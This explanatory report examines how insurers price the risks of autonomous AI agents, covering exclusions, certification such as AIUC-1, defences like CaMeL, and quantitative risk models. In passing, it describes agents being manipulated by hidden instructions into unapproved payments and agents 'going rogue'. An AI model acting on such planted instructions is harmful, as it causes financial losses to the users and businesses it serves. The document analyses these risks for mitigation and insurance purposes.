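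Some insurers are withdrawing instead. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that US state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist policies that do cover AI had limits of at most $25–50 million. Cyber insurers have been less drastic, and most are clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, according to executives and analysts in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). They also say that agents are hard to price because there are few past claims.

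Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that insurers tend to specialise in particular AI risks. Munich Re, for example, focuses on declines in model performance. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes a product backed by Munich Re that pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed threshold. The insurer can base the product's price directly on test results because the insured event is a measured drop in performance.

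Policies for agents that act on their own rely more on descriptions of the customer. The insurer Cowbell launched such a policy for small businesses in November 2026. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists its three AI-specific pricing factors: observability (how the business monitors its agents), autonomy (what authority they have) and governance (which controls apply to them). These factors may be related to the failure rate, but none of them measures it.

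AIUC comes closer to measuring it. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, according to ElevenLabs, a certified voice AI company. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says they include third-party tests at least every three months. ElevenLabs was the first company to buy insurance based on the standard. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations, and that ElevenLabs' platform runs over three million agents.

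Even 5,000 independent tests without a failure would only show, by the rule of three, that the failure probability is below 0.06%, with 95% confidence. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 1,800 failures if three million agents each had one conversation. The simulations are also deliberately harder than ordinary use, so their failure rate is not the rate customers would experience. They seem better suited to comparing agents, or to finding the worst an agent can do, than to estimating a yearly frequency.

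The certificate has other weaknesses. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because they would lose money if certified agents failed.

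### Where verification enters

None of these published accounts lists a proved failure probability as an input to a premium. Trout and colleagues instead recommend "performance evaluations", which simulate normal use and count failures, until insurers have enough claims data.

They do want insurers to reward some guarantees. Their example is CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Many other defences only try to recognise an attack, but CaMeL gives a deterministic guarantee by keeping the user's instructions separate from untrusted data. Like an invariant set, this guarantee holds at every step, so it needs no conversion from a short horizon. It would lower the system factor in the pricing formula.

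The size of a reasonable discount depends on the share of losses that the guarantee covers. If hidden instructions cause 30% of an agent's expected loss, even a perfect defence against them justifies a discount of at most 30%. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

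Formal rules can also help settle claims. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider set money aside and promise that the agent will follow certain rules, such as paying only approved merchants. If a user reports a violation, a program checks the record of the agent's actions and pays the user if the agent broke the rule. In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions and other security information in a structured form.

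A provider would still need a failure rate to decide how much money to set aside, and would have to adjust that rate for errors in the check. In the same tests, the false-positive rate was 6.7%. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs and users report every run. Out of 10,000 runs, the provider would pay for about 64 real violations and 663 false positives. In practice, users would report far fewer runs, because each report requires a deposit that they lose if the check finds no violation.

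Step-bounded probabilities may be most useful before an agent acts, when no conversion is necessary. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a system that prices each consequential action before the agent carries it out and deducts the price from a fixed reserve. The system sends an action for human review when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. If a payment has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss, its expected loss is $10, so a $5 review that prevents the loss is worthwhile. On 1,000 records of coding agents at work, the system's controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Xu and colleagues calculated the losses using rules they wrote to assign costs to actions, because no insurer has a history of claims for agents, so the 72% figure depends on whether those rules are realistic.

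### Frequencies in AI risk models

Forecasters face the same lack of data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the frequency of an initial event, multiplied by the probability that it leads to harm and by the size of the harm. For cyberattacks, it splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, and splits the probability into one for each step of an attack.

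Experts estimate each number first without AI and then with it. For the estimates with AI, they take benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate the number again for a model that can solve tasks up to each level. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each number from its range and multiplies the values together, which produces a probability distribution for yearly damage.

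A verified bound could replace the experts' estimate for one step. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to steal money through a company's payment agent. Half of their messages reach the agent, the agent makes an unapproved payment in 20% of those cases, and the bank fails to stop 10% of the payments. The expected number of thefts is

100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 a year

If a proof limits the agent's probability to 0.001, the expected number falls to 0.005 a year. If there is a 5% chance that the proof does not apply, leaving the agent's probability at 0.2, the expected number is about 0.055 a year, eleven times the figure based on the proof alone.

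The probability of at least one theft in the year is then 3.6%. To get this answer, a simulation has to sample once per simulated year whether the proof applies, and use that result for all 100 attempts. Sampling separately for each attempt gives 5.3%, because it effectively uses the mean rate.

The bound would also have to cover every message the criminals might send and every state the earlier steps of the attack might leave the agent in. The criminals might give up on a well-protected agent and attack something else, so the number of attempts may not stay at 100.

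The other numbers in such a model come from judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, consulted nine cybersecurity experts. For one model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, each expert had to provide 50 estimates. Murray and colleagues tested the review process by sending an expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly altered. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that experts notice some errors, but does not show the unaltered estimates were accurate.

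*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends combining the experts' opinions into a single probability distribution. A forecaster then has to use the whole distribution, because using only its mean would cause the error described above. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, questions whether such methods suit AI, since few people understand both AI development and the relevant area of risk. Language models could provide estimates more cheaply, but the same paper cites research that found them unreliable in some respects.

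### Arguments for and against

The published debate is about calculated failure rates in general and rarely covers rates converted from proofs. Trout and colleagues argue for calculated rates because past claims describe agents that companies no longer use. They estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so a table of claims would be out of date by the time it was reliable. Tests and proofs both apply to the current version of a particular agent, and both can distinguish two agents that use the same model but have different safeguards, which an industry average cannot do.

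Zhu also thinks that insurers cannot wait for a full claims history, but puts less trust in any single number. Zhu recommends that insurers aim for "disciplined uncertainty management rather than statistical precision" and base prices mainly on an agent's permissions and on scenarios of what could go wrong. Murray and colleagues value numbers because they can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and none appears, the modelers know that they need to revise it.

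CSIS argues that the main obstacle is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the controls those customers describe exist. It wants governments to license independent organisations to verify this. CSIS uses "verification" to mean an audit of the customer's systems and practices. Such an audit could confirm that the deployed agent is the one a proof describes, but it would not itself give a failure rate.

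Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, argues that agents do not suit traditional insurance, which depends on identifying specific dangers and calculating their probabilities. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, considers how to price agents an unsettled question because they do not always behave the same way in the same situation and leave too little evidence to reconstruct what they did. Random behaviour alone does not prevent a calculation, since MOSAIC and the barrier certificates both deal with probabilities. Poor records are a more serious problem, because an insurer needs good records to check a calculated rate against real failures.

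Another objection is that a policy may cover events that no proof describes. Cowbell's policy covers actions that an agent takes without a required approval, and a formal rule can express that requirement. But the policy also covers inaccurate outputs and algorithmic discrimination, which are much harder to define formally. In one of Cowbell's examples, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns using outdated tax rates. A proof that the agent takes only permitted actions would not rule out this error if the agent was permitted to file returns.

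The case for a converted rate is therefore strongest for agents with narrow jobs. Xu and colleagues prove that an insurer can learn prices from a finite number of records if the agent has a defined role with limited permissions, and argue that a general-purpose agent without such limits is not insurable. A narrow role also makes an agent easier to verify, because the proof has fewer actions and situations to cover.

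For risks that nobody can price in advance, Afroze proposes mutual pools, in which companies in the same industry share one another's losses. These would follow the example of the shipowners' clubs that have insured maritime liabilities since 1855. A pool could collect more money from its members after a bad year, so it would depend less on an accurate rate. But if its members all used the same AI model, one fault could cause losses for all of them at once, leaving nobody in the pool to pay. CSIS proposes that the US government cover catastrophic losses of this kind.
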